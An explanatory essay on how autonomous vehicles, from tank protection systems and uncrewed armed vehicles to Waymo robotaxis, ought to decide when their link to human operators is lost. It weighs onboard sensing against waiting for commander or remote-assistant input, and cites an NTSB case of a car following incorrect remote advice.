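It is defensible for a vehicle that loses its link to continue on its own sensors if they show enough to choose the right action and the developer has tested the vehicle without the link. A tank's active protection system meets the first condition when defending against a rocket, as does an ordinary car's automatic emergency brake, because neither needs outside information.

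Firing automatically is much harder to justify when the missing information could change the decision. A small drone near a tank may be friendly, and if the tank receives the positions of friendly drones only through its link, its radar can't show whether this one is friendly. The tank can still track the drone, warn the crew and lay smoke, but it should not fire an interceptor without the commander's approval. A warship that has lost its data link should likewise keep using its own radar, but require stronger evidence before it fires at an unidentified aircraft.

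An armed vehicle with no crew may also have relied on the lost link for permission to fire. Directive 3000.09 does not settle whether such a vehicle may go on defending itself. If it protects only itself, it should hold fire, because a mistaken shot could kill someone and holding fire risks only a machine. The case for letting it continue is stronger if it guards a convoy, but only against threats its own sensors can identify reliably, and within time and area limits a commander set beforehand.

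A robotaxi at a dark signal can usually continue, because it can see the other cars, cross slowly and brake if one of them moves. But during the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that followed the four-way-stop rule there might have driven against an officer's signal. A car that can't interpret the officer's gestures should not cross. It should turn onto another street or pull over, if it can do so safely, to avoid blocking the junction.

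Whether to ask for help at all should depend on how long the answer will take. Asking is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of waiting

If the harm from waiting grows in proportion to time, a 15-minute wait does 90 times as much harm as a 10-second one. A car should then request help only if the answer would reduce its chance of a mistake by 90 times as much as would justify the shorter wait. Waymo could send each car the current waiting time, so that when the queue is long, a car with a clear view of an empty junction crosses without requesting help.

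Remote advice can be wrong as well as late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies say their vehicles ignore unsafe advice, but this one did not. Even with a working link, a car therefore needs to check an assistant's answer against its own sensors.
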